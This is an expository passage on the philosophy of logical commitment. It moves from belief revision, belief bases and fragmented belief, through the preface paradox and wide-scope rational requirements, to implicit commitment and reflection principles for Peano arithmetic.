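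She has to give up $m$. She can't keep both of the other two beliefs, because $p$ and $p \leftrightarrow m$ together entail $m$. If we consider only claims built from $p$ and $m$, there are exactly two remainders, meaning largest subsets of $K$ that don't entail $m$:

$$\mathrm{Cn}(\{p\}) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Cn}(\{p \leftrightarrow m\}).$$

If Ana keeps the first remainder and adds that there is no milk, she still believes that Paris is the capital of France. If she keeps the second, she concludes from the lack of milk that Paris is *not* the capital of France. If she treats the two remainders as equally good and keeps only what they share, she has no view on whether Paris is the capital. The AGM postulates allow all three results, so getting the sensible one requires adding a selection function that prefers the first remainder.

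A belief base avoids this problem. It contains only the beliefs that a person holds independently, so Ana's is $\{p, m\}$, and the claim $p \leftrightarrow m$ is *merely derived*. When she removes $m$ and adds $\neg m$, her base becomes $\{p, \neg m\}$. She loses $p \leftrightarrow m$ without having to decide against it, and her new base entails that it is false.

Merely derived beliefs also create a problem when a person regains a belief they had given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son ($a$) and a daughter ($b$), then learns that the book is a novel. They stop believing that she had a child ($c = a \vee b$). Later a reliable source tells them that she did have a child. They should now believe $c$ and have no view about whether it was a son or a daughter. In the AGM model, however, they also regain their beliefs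 in $a$ and $b$.

This happens because the closed set contains "if she had a child, she had a son" ($c \rightarrow a$), which follows from $a$, and every remainder keeps it. If a remainder left it out, adding $c \rightarrow a$ would make the set entail $c$, since remainders are as large as possible. The remainder alone would then entail $(c \rightarrow a) \rightarrow c$, which in classical logic is equivalent to $c$, so it would not be a remainder. The conditional therefore stays, and adding $c$ back restores $a$. The same argument applies to $b$. If the base is $\{a, b\}$, however, removing $c$ leaves nothing, and adding it back gives just $\{c\}$.

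### Same commitments, different revisions

Two people with the same closed commitments can therefore respond differently to the same news. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

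The same could happen with prawns. Suppose Ana's friend Bea shares her three beliefs, but also believes independently that it is wrong to buy farmed prawns, perhaps because of what farms do to mangrove forests:

$$\text{Ana: } \{(f \wedge s) \rightarrow w,\; f,\; s\} \qquad \text{Bea: } \{(f \wedge s) \rightarrow w,\; f,\; s,\; w\}$$

These bases have the same consequences, so Ana and Bea are committed to the same claims about $f$, $s$ and $w$. If both became convinced that prawns can't feel, Ana would lose her commitment to avoid buying them, but Bea would keep hers. To predict this difference, an assistant would need to know which beliefs each of them holds because of others, as well as their current commitments about prawns.

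Defenders of closed sets can also represent the difference by giving Abe and Bob, or Ana and Bea, different selection functions. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how *entrenched* they are, so that people give up the less useful ones first. A ranking can put the belief about Paris above the odd claim about the milk, and Bea's $w$ above the link that would make her give up $w$ along with $f$. The choice between the two methods is partly a matter of convenience, but on either method a closed set alone isn't enough to determine how a person will or should change their mind.

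Being in the base is also different from being explicit. If Ana's friend shows her the argument and she accepts it, she will explicitly believe $w$, but only because of her premises. If she then learned that prawns feel nothing, she ought to drop $w$, so it shouldn't go into her base. If she forgets the argument and remembers only the conclusion, $w$ may become part of her base. A logic that treats every explicit belief as basic would not distinguish these cases.

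### Full belief and probability together

Neither belief sets nor belief bases, in their simple forms, represent how confident Ana is in claims she is unsure about. Ordinary probability theory does, but it has trouble with beliefs that people treat as settled and later give up. If Ana gives probability 1 to there being milk in the fridge, standard updating can never lower it, whatever else she learns. If full belief instead requires only a probability above some threshold, such as 0.95, she can fully believe two claims but not their conjunction. For example, she might give 0.96 to there being milk, 0.96 to there being eggs and only 0.94 to there being both.

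Recent work on more realistic models deals with this by using *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. A person fully believes a claim if its probability is 1 or only infinitesimally less. Let $\delta$ be an infinitesimal, and suppose Ana treats the two questions as independent, with

$$P(m) = 1 - \delta, \qquad P(p) = 1 - \delta^2.$$

She fully believes both claims, and $p \leftrightarrow m$ as well. But $\delta^2$ is infinitely smaller than $\delta$, which represents her being far less willing to give up her belief about Paris than her belief about the milk. Given that there is no milk, the probabilities are

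$$P(p \mid \neg m) = 1 - \delta^2, \qquad P(p \leftrightarrow m \mid \neg m) = \delta^2.$$

So Ana keeps her belief about Paris and rejects the odd claim. When she updates, the model gives "there is no milk" a probability infinitesimally below 1, which lets her change her mind again if she finds a carton behind the juice. The infinitesimals serve as a selection function, and we don't have to suppose that Ana actually has infinitesimal degrees of confidence. As long as the new information is consistent, such models allow exactly the same changes in full belief as AGM revision.

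These models describe how people change their minds more realistically than how they reason. The set of full beliefs is still closed, so if Ana fully believes her three premises, she counts as fully believing that it is wrong to buy farmed prawns. Dropping closure altogether would go too far, since people do draw many simple conclusions. One modest compromise requires only that a person who fully believes two sentences built from the same two basic claims also fully believes their conjunction. The requirement is limited to two basic claims because doubts add up as more are combined. For each of twenty items in her kitchen, Ana might be sure that she has some left, yet still suspect that one of the twenty has run out.

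## Inconsistent beliefs and the option of giving up a premise

If Ana is sure that she still has each of the twenty items in her kitchen, but also believes, and doesn't just suspect, that one of them has run out, her beliefs can't all be true. Most people have some inconsistent beliefs, usually without noticing. This is a problem for the idea that people are committed to whatever follows from their beliefs, because in classical logic every claim follows from an inconsistent set. Even people with consistent beliefs can respond to an unwelcome consequence by giving up one of the beliefs that led to it.

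### Committed to everything

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Williams imagines that Ada accepts the axioms of arithmetic but also believes, because of bad testimony, that the theorem is false. The axioms entail the theorem, so her beliefs are inconsistent. She is therefore committed to every claim, including the claim that she doesn't exist, by the same steps that led from a contradiction about Ana's shop to the claim that the moon is made of cheese.

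The internalist conception of commitment doesn't help, because Ada herself accepts the classical rules. Being careful can't protect her either, since she may believe something that conflicts with a commitment she hasn't worked out. This happened to Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, whose axioms for set theory seemed sound until Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Skovgaard-Olsen uses the case to show that inconsistent beliefs need not be irrational, since Frege would have been irrational only if he had ignored the letter.

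Logicians call this result explosion, and it makes a list of commitments useless. If $A$ is inconsistent, $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ contains every sentence, so Ada and Frege would have the same commitments. Their belief bases would still differ, but we couldn't learn anything by working out what follows from them. One response is to calculate commitments with a weaker logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything. Williams instead adapts an idea from Robert Stalnaker, whose theory of belief faced a similar problem.

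### Stalnaker's belief states

In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker argued that belief itself is closed under entailment. On his theory, a person is in one or more *belief states*, which work like the frames of mind in Fagin and Halpern's logic of local reasoning. The person believes a claim if at least one of these states allows only possible worlds where the claim is true. So anyone who believes a claim also believes whatever it entails.

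Williams reconstructs two arguments for this, both based on Stalnaker's account of what gives a belief its content. Roughly, a state is the belief that grass is green if it meets two conditions. When all goes well, the person is in that state only if grass is green, and because it is. The person is also disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires in a world where grass is green. Fermat's Last Theorem is true in every possible world, so "grass is green and Fermat's Last Theorem is true" is true in exactly the same worlds as "grass is green". Any state that meets the conditions for one belief therefore meets them for the other. Stalnaker concludes that anyone who believes one believes both.

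The other argument concerns a hungry man who raises his hand. He believes that a person in a red hat will get food if and only if they raise their hand, and that he is wearing a red hat. Neither belief alone explains why he raises his hand. In some worlds where his hat is red, people in red hats go hungry whatever they do, and in some worlds where the rule holds, his hat is blue. So the state that guides his action must combine the content of both beliefs. But then he has no separate state for the belief that his hat is red, so we can credit him with that belief only by saying that he believes whatever his whole state entails.

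Both arguments depend on explaining belief through causes and successful action. Williams prefers an account on which a person believes whatever would make the best sense of their conduct as a response to reasons. This account can distinguish between claims that are true in the same worlds. For example, Lois Lane may have good reason to believe that Clark Kent is in front of her and no reason to believe that Superman is, although they are the same man.

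Stalnaker also has to reinterpret Ada's apparent belief that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The theorem is true in every possible world, so on his theory she can't believe that it is false. He can say only that she believes a certain *sentence* is true, without believing the impossible proposition it expresses.

His theory does better with ordinary conflicts. Suppose Ana has one belief state in which her shop closes at eight and another in which it doesn't. She believes both claims, but no single state contains both, so she doesn't believe their conjunction and nothing absurd follows. Her mind is divided into *fragments*, each consistent.

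### Beliefs held together

Williams keeps the ordinary view that people fail to believe many consequences of their beliefs, and uses fragments to limit their commitments. Beliefs in the same fragment are *co-believed*, which means that they interact in the person's thinking. A person is committed only to what follows from beliefs they hold together in this way. If the fragments are $F_1, \dots, F_k$, the person's commitments are

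$$\mathrm{Cn}(F_1) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{Cn}(F_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathrm{Cn}(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_k).$$

If Ada holds the axioms in one fragment and the bad testimony in another, she is committed to both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation. This result is awkward, but it does not commit her to unrelated claims, such as that the moon is made of cheese.

Co-belief would be a suspicious invention if its only use were to prevent explosion. Williams argues that we need it anyway to explain what people do. Harry and Sally share four beliefs about a patio: it is square, one side is 8 m long, another is 7 m long, and its area is 49 m². At the store each buys 49 m² of paving, but Harry buys 28 m of fencing and Sally buys 30 m. If the patio has right-angled corners, different selections from their beliefs support different purchases:

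| Beliefs used together | Fencing | Paving |
|---|---|---|
| Sides of 8 m and 7 m | 30 m | 56 m² |
| Square, with a side of 7 m | 28 m | 49 m² |
| Square, with a side of 8 m | 32 m | 64 m² |
| Square, with an area of 49 m² | 28 m | 49 m² |

Harry and Sally have the same four beliefs, so those beliefs alone can't explain why they bought different amounts of fencing. Williams explains the difference by saying that Sally co-believes the two lengths, while Harry co-believes that the patio is square and that one side is 7 m. This commits Sally to the view that the fence must be 30 m long, and Harry to the view that it must be 28 m. When they buy paving, both rely on their belief about the area. Williams therefore has to give up the simpler account's claim that two people with the same beliefs always have the same commitments.

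The example makes a good case that people combine the same beliefs in different ways, but it also shows how hard it is to find out which ones they combine. Harry would also have bought 28 m of fencing if he had relied on the shape and the area. We could ask him, but the question might lead him to combine beliefs he had kept apart.

### The price of fragments

Dividing Ada's beliefs into fragments doesn't help if a single belief contradicts itself. Suppose she seems to believe one long conjunction of the axioms and the negation of the theorem. Williams may have to follow Stalnaker and deny that she really believes it, even if she would sincerely say it. The internalist conception reduces this problem, because only beliefs that are contradictory by the person's own rules cause trouble. The philosopher Graham Priest believes that some contradictions are true, but he rejects the rule that a contradiction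 entails everything, so he isn't committed to everything. Williams adds that people might accept a rule in some fragments and not in others. Ada's conjunction would then be harmless if its fragment lacks the rule that lets everything follow from it.

On this account, if Ana's three beliefs about prawns are in separate fragments, she isn't yet committed to the view that buying farmed prawns is wrong. Williams would reply that an ideal thinker has a unified mind, so people should normally combine compatible fragments. Ana's beliefs are compatible, and if she combined them as she should, she would have the commitment. We can therefore criticize her almost as before, but now for failing to connect her beliefs.

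This reply is weaker when fragments conflict. Suppose Harry believes $p$ in one fragment and "if $p$ then $q$" in another, and the two fragments contradict each other in many ways. Williams holds that Harry isn't committed to $q$ and may do best to suspend judgment about $q$. In other cases, a person has three fragments, and any two are compatible but all three together are not. The ideal of unity doesn't settle which two to join first.

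We can avoid these complications for many everyday questions. We take the few relevant beliefs, check that they are consistent and work out what follows, as we did with Ana. We need something like co-belief when those beliefs conflict, as Harry's and Sally's do.

### Harman's four objections

Even when people's beliefs are consistent, it is unclear what they should do when those beliefs entail something. Harman's doubts about this have shaped the debate. Hartry Field summarized them as four problems, which Skovgaard-Olsen uses to test any proposed rule. People may do best to drop a premise (*revision*), they shouldn't store trivial consequences (*clutter*), and they can't recognize everything that follows from their beliefs (*unrecognized consequences*). It can also be rational to keep beliefs that one knows to be inconsistent, if one doesn't know how to repair them (*tolerable inconsistency*).

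Some philosophers, including Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) in *In Defense of Clutter*, criticize the objection about clutter, but doubts about that objection don't create a duty to collect trivial beliefs.

The sentence "This sentence is not true" shows how an inconsistency can be tolerable. If it is true, it isn't true, and if it isn't true, things are as it says, so it is true. Most people's beliefs about truth lead to this contradiction, and few people have the time or ability to work out which belief to change. Harman thinks they should usually accept that the contradiction is there and try to isolate it. This is similar to Williams's fragmentation, except that Harman's advice is for people who know about the conflict.

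### Wide and narrow scope

The objection about revision matters most for Ana, and the usual reply to it depends on where we put the word "requires". Let $P$ mean that Ana believes her three premises, let $Q$ mean that she believes it is wrong to buy farmed prawns, and let $R$ mean "rationality requires that". Two different rules might apply to her once the question comes up:

$$\text{Narrow scope: } P \rightarrow R(Q) \qquad\qquad \text{Wide scope: } R(P \rightarrow Q)$$

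On the narrow-scope rule, if Ana believes the premises, rationality requires her to believe the conclusion. Since she does believe them, we can *detach* the requirement and say that she is required to believe the conclusion. On the wide-scope rule, rationality requires her not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion. She can comply by accepting the conclusion or by giving up a premise, so we can't detach a requirement to believe the conclusion from the fact that she believes the premises.

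John Broome is the best-known defender of wide-scope requirements. Shpall (2011), in *Wide and narrow scope*, gives a reason to prefer them. Suppose a man believes, on terrible evidence, that he ought to spit on *Las Meninas*, the painting by Velázquez. It seems irrational to believe that you ought to do something and not intend to do it. A narrow-scope requirement against this would require the man to intend to spit on the painting, whereas a wide-scope one would let him comply by dropping his belief. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, also gives the requirement about means and ends wide scope, so that a person must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end.

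The wide-scope rule doesn't make the conclusion optional in every case. If rationality required Ana to keep all three premises, for example because the evidence for them was overwhelming, then by a standard principle for reasoning about requirements we could conclude that she must accept the conclusion too:

$$R(P),\; R(P \rightarrow Q) \;\vdash\; R(Q).$$

Everything then depends on $R(P)$, and the fact that Ana currently believes her premises doesn't establish it.

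### Commitment without requirement

Shpall accepts wide-scope requirements but thinks they are incomplete. In his example, Bob and Bill each believe they ought to ask Jenny on a date. Bill has good evidence that she would like to go. She has treated Bob with nothing but scorn, and he is in no state to cope with a rejection. According to Shpall, both men would do something rational, in the same respect, by forming the intention to ask her, but only Bob would do something rational by giving up the belief. The wide-scope requirement treats these two ways of complying alike, so it can't explain the difference between Bob and Bill.

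Broome has suggested that rationality *permits* people to base an intention on a belief about what they ought to do. Shpall answers that it isn't permissible to base an intention on a belief one shouldn't have. We also can't say that the belief always provides a *reason* for the intention, because then the man in the museum could create a reason to spit on a painting just by believing that he ought to.

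Shpall therefore proposes that *rational commitment* is a separate, narrow-scope relation. Someone who believes the premises of a valid argument is committed to believing its conclusion. But people can escape a commitment by giving up the attitudes that created it, and other considerations can outweigh it. Adam, who believes everything in the Bible and thinks the Bible says that the world was made in six days, is committed to believing that it was. We can say this and still hold that he ought not to believe it.

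A commitment is weaker than a requirement, but Shpall thinks it is stronger than an ordinary reason. Ana has a reason to give money to many good causes, and her friends can't fairly criticize her for ignoring most of them. But if she accepted a moral theory that committed her to giving to Doctors Without Borders, they could fairly criticize her for not intending to.

Shpall also compares John and Jim, who accept the same badly supported moral theory. John often forms the intentions he thinks the theory calls for and Jim never does, so John seems more rational. This comparison supports Shpall less than the case of Bob and Bill does, because a wide-scope requirement can already explain it. Such a requirement rules out believing that you ought to do something while not intending to do it, as Jim does.

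The distinction between commitment and requirement is still useful because it lets us say what follows from Ana's view without telling her to believe it. But Shpall holds that failing to satisfy a commitment is always bad in some way, which is too strong for trivial consequences. Nothing is wrong with Ana if she never comes to believe that either prawns can feel or Lisbon is in Peru. Levi's qualification that people must fulfil their commitments as occasions arise would solve this problem. It would not prevent explosion, because Ada would still have an outweighable commitment to every claim, so Shpall's account also needs some restriction like co-belief.

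### Rules for speakers and listeners

A *bridge principle* connects a fact about entailment to a norm for belief. The philosopher John MacFarlane compared 36 of them and thought that the aims they should meet pull against one another. Skovgaard-Olsen tries to avoid the trade-off by using Brandom's scorekeeping, so that the norms govern what people commit themselves to in public. Suppose $A$ and $B$ together entail $C$. The first two principles are:

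1. The speaker ought to see to it that, if they acknowledge commitments to $A$ and $B$ and someone challenges these by way of $C$, they acknowledge a commitment to $C$.
2. If the speaker acknowledges commitments to $A$ and $B$, the scorekeeper is permitted to attribute a consequential commitment to $C$.

Acknowledging a commitment to $C$ means accepting that an objection to $C$ counts against $A$ and $B$. If Marco tells Ana that her views about prawns can't be right because there is obviously nothing wrong with buying farmed prawns, she can't reply that she never mentioned buying them.

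The principles handle three of Harman's objections well. The first principle has wide scope, so Ana can respond to Marco by withdrawing a premise. Clutter isn't a problem, because nobody is likely to challenge her with a claim about prawns and Lisbon. Ana also doesn't have to find every consequence herself, since she only has to answer for those that someone raises. Marco doesn't have to find them all either, because the second principle gives him a permission and not a duty.

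MacFarlane worried that rules of this kind reward ignorance, since people who don't know what follows from their beliefs would be free to believe what they liked. Skovgaard-Olsen replies that the duty to answer challenges never lapses, so a speaker always has some motive to find out what they may have to defend. That helps in public debate, but if nobody ever challenges Ana, she can comply with the first principle all her life without thinking about her Friday order, whereas Levi's duty applies to her even when there is no one to challenge her.

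Answering the objection about tolerable inconsistency requires additional rules. A person who has promised to be in two places at once can't keep both promises, but nobody would conclude that they promised to do everything. Skovgaard-Olsen treats inconsistent claims similarly. The speaker may keep them for now, but the scorekeeper withholds entitlement to the claims that conflict, so that others don't rely on them. The second principle alone would still let a scorekeeper attribute any claim at all to Ada. Skovgaard-Olsen therefore adds that scorekeepers should stop deriving consequences from a group of claims once they find a contradiction in it. Listeners who don't know that the axioms entail Fermat's Last Theorem can't apply this rule to Ada, but they also can't use the contradiction to derive anything absurd.

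There is some evidence that people follow logical norms better in discussion than alone. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards marked D, K, 3 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. Usually only about 10% get it right. When groups discussed the problem, about 70% did, and transcripts show that some groups worked out an answer that no member had at the start. Skovgaard-Olsen takes such results as a reason to look for logical norms in argument. But the results don't show how people respond to a conclusion they would rather not accept, as Ana's might be.

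### The preface paradox

The clearest case of tolerable inconsistency is the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, describe a historian called Jay who has written a book containing the claims $C_1, \dots, C_n$. Jay has checked each claim carefully and believes it. He also knows that long books contain mistakes, so he writes in the preface that at least one of the claims is false:

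$$\neg(C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n).$$

Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true. Suppose the book contains 300 claims, Jay is 99% sure of each, and he treats them as independent. His confidence that the book has no errors should be only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

The obvious solution is to deny that people who believe several claims must also believe their conjunction. Lissia and Sprenger show that this isn't enough. Suppose the book makes only three claims. The remark in the preface, that at least one of them is false, is logically equivalent to

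$$C_3 \rightarrow (C_2 \rightarrow \neg C_1).$$

Jay believes $C_3$, so by modus ponens (the rule that lets us infer "$B$" from "if $A$ then $B$" and "$A$") he infers $C_2 \rightarrow \neg C_1$. He also believes $C_2$, so he infers $\neg C_1$, which contradicts his belief that $C_1$. He reaches this contradiction without forming a conjunction, and the same method works for a book of any length.

Their own solution lets a person combine two beliefs only if they don't already reject the combination. If Jay thinks that the book contains a single error, he can believe any conjunction that leaves out one of his claims, while rejecting the conjunction of all of them. The drawback is that he must either believe or disbelieve every conjunction of his claims. He couldn't, for example, suspend judgment about whether his third chapter is free of mistakes, though doing so seems perfectly sensible.

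Skovgaard-Olsen asks readers to keep two scores for Jay. The first records what he undertakes to defend as author of the chapters, and it may well be consistent. The second records what he says in the preface, where he assesses his own work as a reader would. It is inconsistent, because Jay is still committed to each claim while denying that they are all true. Readers withhold entitlement from the second score but can still use the chapters' claims one at a time, remembering that Jay is fallible. This is good advice for readers, but it helps Jay less because he still believes everything on both scores.

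The preface paradox is also harder for Williams's account than the patio case. Harry and Sally would change their minds if they put their four beliefs together. Jay has already put his together, which led him to write the preface, and he still has good reason to keep them all. To avoid explosion, Williams would have to say that Jay doesn't co-believe them. But then it seems best for Jay to have a divided mind, which is hard to reconcile with Williams's ideal of unity.

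A version of the paradox arises even if we apply closure only to what people *know*, although no one can know something false. In *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, Hong (2023) imagines that Xin writes a book of things she takes herself to know, and God tells her that exactly one of them is false. If she knew all the others, and could come to know whatever followed from what she knew, she could deduce which claim was false, and that is absurd. Hong keeps closure only by concluding that in any given context people don't know much.

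Obligations can conflict in the same way. Lissia and Sprenger describe Laura, a perfectionist historian whose therapist advises her, for good reasons, to leave one mistake in her new book. But for each claim in the book, she also has good reason to report it correctly, so she can't do everything she ought to do.

### What Ana's premises leave open

Jay can reasonably reject the conjunction of his claims because small doubts about 300 claims add up to a large one. Ana has only three premises. When premises entail a conclusion, a person's doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than the sum of their doubts about the premises. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are Ana's premises and $w$ is the claim that it is wrong to buy farmed prawns, then

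$$1 - P(w) \;\le\; (1 - P(p_1)) + (1 - P(p_2)) + (1 - P(p_3)).$$

If she is 95% sure of each premise, she should be at least 85% sure that buying farmed prawns is wrong. She can't dismiss the conclusion the way Jay dismisses the claim that his book is perfect.

But the same inequality limits how sure she can be of her premises. Suppose that after careful thought Ana is 60% sure that there is nothing wrong with buying farmed prawns. Her doubts about the three premises must then add up to at least 60%, so she must doubt at least one of them by 20% or more. If her doubts add up to less than 60%, she has to become less sure of a premise or more sure of the conclusion, and the inequality doesn't determine which. That depends on how good the evidence about prawns and farms is, and on how well her principle fits her other moral judgments.

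She isn't free to drop whichever premise is most convenient. If she stops believing that prawns can feel just because she wants to go on eating them, she escapes her commitment but now holds a view that her evidence doesn't support. She does nothing wrong if she stops believing it because better experiments suggest that prawns can't feel, and the argument then gives her no reason to change her order. Whether she should stop buying prawns therefore depends on which premises she ought to keep, which can't be worked out from the premises alone.

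## Commitments beyond logical consequence

Ana's commitment about prawns follows logically from her premises, and Brandom's wider notion adds only inferences that depend on what words mean. Some philosophers think accepting a theory can also commit a person to claims that don't follow from it. They have studied this most closely in arithmetic, where logicians can prove that certain claims don't follow.

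### What arithmetic can't prove about itself

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few axioms fix how addition and multiplication work. The rest are instances of induction, one for each property that the language of PA can express: if 0 has the property, and $n + 1$ has it whenever $n$ does, then every number has it.

PA is consistent if no contradiction, such as $0 = 1$, follows from its axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is:

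1. Give every sentence and every proof a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers.
2. Construct a sentence $G$ that PA proves to be equivalent to "there is no proof of $G$ in PA".
3. Suppose there were a proof of $G$. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so PA would also prove that this proof exists. By step 2, it would then prove "not $G$" and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, there is no proof of $G$.
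4. We can carry out step 3 within PA. PA therefore proves "if PA is consistent, there is no proof of $G$", and hence "if PA is consistent, then $G$".
5. If PA also proved that it was consistent, it would prove $G$, and by step 3 it would be inconsistent.

Logicians write the consistency statement as

$$\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA}): \quad \neg\,\mathrm{Prov}_{\mathrm{PA}}(\ulcorner 0 = 1 \urcorner).$$

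Here $\neg$ means "not", $\ulcorner 0 = 1 \urcorner$ is the code number of the sentence $0 = 1$, and $\mathrm{Prov}_{\mathrm{PA}}$ is a formula that picks out the code numbers of the sentences PA proves. The formula has to describe the axioms as a person would list them. If it described them as "the largest consistent part of this list", consistency would be trivial to prove, but the proof would not show that the whole list is consistent.

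Consistency is the least we expect of a theory we accept. We also expect everything it proves to be true. No single sentence of PA can express this, because no formula in its language defines truth for that language. Logicians use *reflection principles* instead, which cover one formula at a time. For a theory $S$, the *uniform reflection principle* consists of all sentences of the form

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Prov}_S(\ulcorner \varphi(\dot{x}) \urcorner) \rightarrow \varphi(x)\big).$$

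Here $\forall x$ means "for every number $x$", and $\varphi(x)$ is any formula about $x$, such as "$x$ is even or odd". The dot means that we put the numeral for $x$ into the formula before taking its code number. So each sentence means that if $S$ proves that a particular number has a certain property, the number has it. The simpler *local* principle, $\mathrm{Prov}_S(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) \rightarrow \varphi$, covers only complete sentences. When $\varphi$ is $0 = 1$, the local principle implies that $S$ is consistent, since $0 = 1$ is false.

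### From trust to commitment

In 1939 Alan Turing studied the effect of adding such principles to a theory as new axioms. The stronger theory has a consistency statement of its own that it can't prove, so we can repeat the process. Solomon Feferman developed this idea and interpreted it philosophically. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) quotes him as writing in 1962 that the added axioms express "a certain trust" in the old ones. By 1988 Feferman was describing reflection as a way to find out what someone who accepts a theory "ought to accept" on the same grounds.

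Walter Dean, who criticizes this idea, named it the *implicit commitment thesis*. In his formulation, accepting a mathematical theory $S$ also commits a person to "various additional statements". Accepting $S$ presupposes these statements, which can be expressed in the language of $S$ but are neither proved nor refuted by the axioms of $S$.

The main argument for the thesis is that it seems incoherent to accept a theory while doubting its consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence in its language and be useless as a guide to numbers. Brauer (*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, 2022) accepts this point but finds it too practical, because relying on consistency in our work does not give us evidence for it.

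Another argument for the consistency of PA uses the idea of truth. The axioms are true, and the rules of proof lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem is true. Since $0 = 1$ isn't true, it isn't a theorem. The argument is good, but it adds a theory of truth to PA. If consistency follows from the two together, anyone who accepts both is committed to it by ordinary entailment. That leaves open what someone who accepts only PA is committed to.

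### People who stop at the axioms

Dean objects that some people have a coherent reason for accepting a theory, but that reason doesn't give them grounds to accept anything the theory doesn't prove. He calls such a theory *epistemically stable*. His main example is finitism, which limits mathematics to finite objects and to operations we can carry out on them. William Tait argued in 1981 that finitist mathematics is exactly what primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) proves. A finitist thinks of numbers as finite sequences, such as rows of strokes, and builds up functions by repetition. Addition repeats the step of adding one stroke, and multiplication repeats addition.

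A finitist who was committed to uniform reflection would be committed to mathematics that finitism rules out. Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, explain why, using elementary arithmetic (EA), a theory even weaker than PRA. If we add uniform reflection for EA to EA, we get all of PA's induction axioms. These allow us to define functions, such as the Ackermann function, that are not primitive recursive and so, on Tait's account, not finitist.

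Dean's other example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA contains exactly the truths we can see directly from our grasp of the natural numbers. We also need the ideas of provability and consistency to see that Gödel's sentence $G$ is true, so our reason for accepting PA doesn't extend to $G$. *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It builds on Michael Dummett's idea that no fixed set of axioms captures our concept of number, and treats reflection as the principle by which we extend any set we have.

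The finitist is a hard case for the thesis because the charge of incoherence is aimed at someone who accepts a theory but doubts its consistency, and the finitist can accept each proof in PRA without having any view about PRA as a whole.

### A core that everyone can accept

Nicolai and Piazza reply that Dean's examples refute only a strong version of the thesis. They divide a person's implicit commitments into a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part, or *semantic core*, consists of basic principles about truth, such as the claim that all the axioms of $S$ are true. For any theory at least as strong as EA, the core is *conservative*, meaning that adding it to the theory lets us prove nothing new in the original language.

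The argument from truth to consistency needs induction on the length of proofs: if all theorems with proofs of up to $n$ lines are true, so are those with proofs of $n + 1$ lines. The core doesn't include induction for properties defined using "true", so it doesn't support the argument by itself. Whether a person is also committed to this induction depends on why they accept the theory. Someone who accepts induction for any property will apply it to truth and conclude that PA is consistent, while someone who accepts it only for properties of numbers may stop at the core.

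The compromise accommodates the finitist by weakening the thesis. In Dean's version, accepting $S$ brings new commitments in the language of $S$, but the core's new commitments all use the word "true". Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, separates the two versions and concedes that Dean's original thesis probably can't be reconciled with his original notion of stability. The weaker thesis no longer implies that everyone who accepts PA is committed to its consistency.

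### Two principles that lead to reflection

Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A theory of implicit commitment*, defend the stronger thesis. They write $\mathcal{I}(\tau)$ for the implicit commitments of someone who justifiably believes a theory $\tau$, and propose two principles:

- *Invariance*: if a simple procedure turns every proof in $\tau'$ into a proof of the same sentence in $\tau$, and EA can verify that it does, then $\mathcal{I}(\tau') \subseteq \mathcal{I}(\tau)$.
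- *Axiomatic reflection*: if EA proves that $\varphi(x)$ is an axiom of $\tau$ for every number $x$, then $\forall x\,\varphi(x)$ is in $\mathcal{I}(\tau)$.

Both look modest, but together they yield uniform reflection. Choose a formula $\varphi$ and consider all sentences of this form, for particular numbers $x$ and $y$:

> If $y$ is the code of a proof of $\varphi(x)$ in PA, then $\varphi(x)$.

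PA proves each of these conditionals. If $y$ codes such a proof, PA proves $\varphi(x)$, and so proves the conditional. If it doesn't, PA proves this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its "if" part is false. Since PA already proves all these conditionals, invariance implies that a person who believes PA has all the commitments of the theory that adds them to PA as axioms. Axiomatic reflection then adds the general claim that the conditional holds for all $x$ and $y$, which is uniform reflection for $\varphi$.

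*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) states the result for theories as weak as one that Nicolai and Piazza think suited to Edward Nelson, who doubted even that $2^x$ exists for every number $x$. If the two principles are right, almost everyone who accepts a set of axioms is committed to more than those axioms entail. But a defender of stability can reject axiomatic reflection. PA proves each of the sentences above but not always the generalization, so commitment goes beyond consequence at the step from the sentences to the generalization. Łełyk and Nicolai also set aside human limits by assuming that the believer is logically omniscient.

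### Noticing what one relies on

Horsten asks how a person could actually come to believe that PA is consistent. Suppose a mathematician called Nora fully accepts PA and has never considered the question. Her reflection has three stages:

1. She notices that she is disposed to accept PA's axioms, including any instance of induction, and whatever she proves from them.
2. She realizes that if she derived a contradiction, her commitment to the whole project would collapse. She can now either accept PA more cautiously or come to believe that it is consistent.
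3. She works out that a sentence of arithmetic expresses this belief, and accepts $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$.

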